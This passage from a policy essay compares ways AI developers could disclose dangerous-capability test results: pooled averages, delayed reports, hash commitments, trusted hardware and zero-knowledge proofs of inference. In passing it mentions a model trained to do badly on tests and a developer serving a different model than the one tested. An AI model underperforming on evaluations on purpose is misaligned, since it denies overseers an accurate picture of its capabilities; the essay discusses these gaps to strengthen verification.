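In a group this small, though, the others are easy to identify. B knows that it scored 30. If it tests C's released model and gets 40, it can multiply the average by three and subtract to find A's score:

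(3 × 50) − 30 − 40 = 80

Members of the public could do the same whenever a new developer joins. If last quarter's report gave an average of 35 for B and C, and this quarter's gives 50 for all three, the newcomer must have scored 150 − 70 = 80. Publishing ranges instead of exact averages would make this harder, as would refusing to publish for groups of fewer than, say, ten. But METR counted only twelve published safety frameworks in December 2025, and probably only a few developers are near any one threshold at once. California's anonymised reports on serious incidents may have the same problem.

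### Periodic reports and fixed delays

Developers publish most of their safety results when they release a model. Careful work is hard then because staff are busy with the launch and managers want to clear anything that blocks it. A report due every three months avoids some of this rush and can cover models the company never releases. Anthropic's Risk Reports already follow this kind of schedule.

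The disadvantage of periodic reporting is that a company may start using a new model internally just after one report and keep using it until the next. Readers then have to judge the new model by an older model's results, which is safe only if the company's protections would also be adequate for a somewhat more capable model.

A fixed delay could make developers more willing to include sensitive results. For example, a developer might publish a model's status at once and its detailed scores six months later. The delay should run from the date of the test, because a developer that could choose the starting date could also postpone the determination.

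Secrecy about capabilities loses much of its value as other developers catch up. In a study of cybersecurity skills, the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two models were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer therefore has little reason after half a year to hide how well its model did on a general cybersecurity test, though it may still want to protect its training method.

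A fixed delay does not suit some information hazards. A correct answer to a question about making a pathogen may be as dangerous in two years as it is today, and a software flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it.

A long delay also means the public gets evidence about models that are no longer the best. Hyperight reports that performance in some of the areas the Institute tested was doubling every eight months. At that rate, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L ÷ 8) over a delay of L months. The figure dates from December 2025, so the table also includes a doubling time of four months.

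| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

Quarterly reports add to the delay. With a six-month delay and a report every three months, a result would be six to nine months old when it appeared.

Delay weakens audience costs too, since people care less about an old breach. If the expected penalty in the example starts at $90 million and halves every six months, it is $45 million after six months, still slightly more than the $40 million the developer would save by breaking its promise. After a year it is $22.5 million, which is too little to deter the developer. These considerations favour publishing the status immediately and most scores within about six months, or sooner if other developers catch up faster.

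### Fixing the record with a hash

A developer that promises to publish its evidence in six months could change it in the meantime. Publishing a hash of the evidence now, called a hash commitment, would expose the change. A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that share one.

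A developer could use a hash function as follows:

1. On 1 March, before testing a model, it writes its thresholds, test questions and scoring rules in a file, adds a long random number, and computes the file's hash.
2. It publishes the hash somewhere it cannot alter the date, such as a regulator's website.
3. On 1 April, after the tests, it does the same with a file that contains the results and a hash of the model's weights.
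4. On 1 October it publishes both files, including the random numbers.
5. Anyone can hash the files and compare the strings with those published in March and April.

If the developer had quietly raised its threshold in May, the March string would no longer match. Without the random number, an outsider who knew that a file contained only "met", "not met" or "not ruled out" could hash all three phrases and see which one matched.

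The developer can also reveal part of a record and keep the rest sealed. To do this, it builds a Merkle tree by hashing each item separately, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash is left. If the record has 1,024 items, the developer can later prove that any one of them was in the original by publishing that item and ten hashes. It could release a test's scores this way without releasing the dangerous answers.

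A matching hash proves only that the developer did not alter the record after the date of the commitment. The results may already have been false, the test may have been too easy, or the developer may have run twenty tests and recorded five. The developer could also seal two files, one in which the model meets the threshold and one in which it doesn't, and later open only the one it prefers. To prevent this, a regulator could allow one commitment for each scheduled date and treat any unopened file as a breach.

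Even so, a hash commitment would preserve the evidence a developer had when it declared a trigger "not met", which a later test of the model cannot recover. If the model turned out to have the capability, the sealed record would help an honest developer defend itself and make it hard for a dishonest one to invent an excuse.

### Running the test in secure hardware

Special hardware can show that a score came from a real test, which a hash cannot do. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner cannot look into or tamper with while a program is running. The chip hashes the loaded program and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

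In an attested evaluation, the developer would load its model onto the chip, and an outside tester would load the questions and the scoring program. The chip would run the test and release the score with a signed statement identifying the program and weights used. The tester would not see the weights, and the developer could not train a model on the questions because it would not see them. The public would get the score and could check the signature.

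This takes little extra computing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, in which the chip's secure mode reduced output by 2.9 per cent when handling 64 requests at once and by 15.4 per cent when handling one. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces work on similar technology to protect model weights and users' data rather than to prove evaluation results.

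Song objects that this arrangement moves the public's trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer. An attacker who stole the manufacturer's keys or found a flaw in its software could forge a statement. The method also works only on suitable chips, which Song notes do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A genuine score also does not prove that the test was a good one, because the developer might load an older model than the one its engineers use, or one it had trained to do badly on this kind of question.

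### Proving what a model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret behind it or having to trust a chip manufacturer. Here the statement is that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular question, and the secret is the model's weights.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, much like a hash. When the model answers a question, a program called a prover turns the calculation into a large set of equations. The checker tests random combinations of these equations, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Checking takes far less computation than running the model, and the checker never sees the weights.

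Until recently such proofs were too slow for large models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog, cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. The preprint did not describe its experimental set-up. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, with proofs of only a few kilobytes, but reports results for layers much smaller than those of a leading model.

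On 2 November 2026 Anthropic and several academic collaborators released FlashProve, a much faster prototype. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

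The table compares FlashProve with two other systems from November 2026 and one from 2025. The figures for zkGPT come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The times are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different statements.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
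| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one H100, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics chip | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one response, checking a sample of the calculation | Designed to, but part of the security proof is unfinished |

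FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as an ordinary system processing the same text. That is a heavy burden for a company answering millions of customers, but not for one running an evaluation. For a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each filling a 1,024-token request, one H100 could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours. Checking the proofs would take just under five hours.

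Other methods need less computation but give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a provider commits to the steps of a calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals the parts that a checker asks for. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older zero-knowledge system, but the provider must reveal some of the model's weights. Song's system also checks only a sample, and by default it accepts a response even if just under half of the calculation, measured by the amount of computation, is wrong.

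FlashProve has limits that matter for capability triggers. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far too few for a test in which a model spends hours breaking into a computer network. It also proves the output of a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the simplified model's first choice at every token. Solberg reports disagreement on 6.8 per cent of tokens in one set of texts. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 attempts.

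The checker also needs to see the question and the answer. FlashProve hides the weights, but a public proof that a model had answered a dangerous biology question correctly would reveal the answer. A developer could instead show such proofs to a trusted reviewer. In principle, a larger proof could also cover the scoring, so that the public would learn the score without seeing the questions.

Even a perfect proof is better at showing that a trigger has been met than that it hasn't, because success on a test is strong evidence of a capability, but a model that fails may still have it. The same is true of outsiders' own tests of released models. These proofs therefore give the least support to a finding of "not met", which outsiders most need to check.

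These proofs are more useful for confirming which model someone tested. An outside evaluator could check that the company was serving customers the same model it had supplied for testing, and a regulator could check that it served only approved models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development. But a company could run a different model internally without producing a proof for it. According to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*, Anthropic has not announced plans to use the system in its own products.

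### The four compared

The ratings below are for each method used alone, with the developer making its own determinations.

| | Audience costs | Outside scrutiny | Competitive exposure | Information hazard | Used or only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status register | Strong if the determinations are honest | Weak | Low, except for research automation | Low | Single announcements used; standing register only proposed |
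| Pooled results | Weak, because nobody knows whom to blame | Useful for the field, weak for any one developer | Low in large groups, high in small ones | Low if the tester withholds the questions | Used for UK government test results; pooled trigger status only proposed |
| Delayed reports | Weaker as the delay grows | Strong once the evidence is out | Falls as other developers catch up | Low for most scores, but some details never become safe | Periodic reports used; fixed delays for sensitive results only proposed |
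| Cryptographic disclosure | Weak until the developer reveals the status | Strong on whether a record or output is genuine, weak on whether the test was good | Low | Low for sealed records; high if a public proof includes a dangerous answer | Research prototypes for model outputs; only proposed for trigger evidence |
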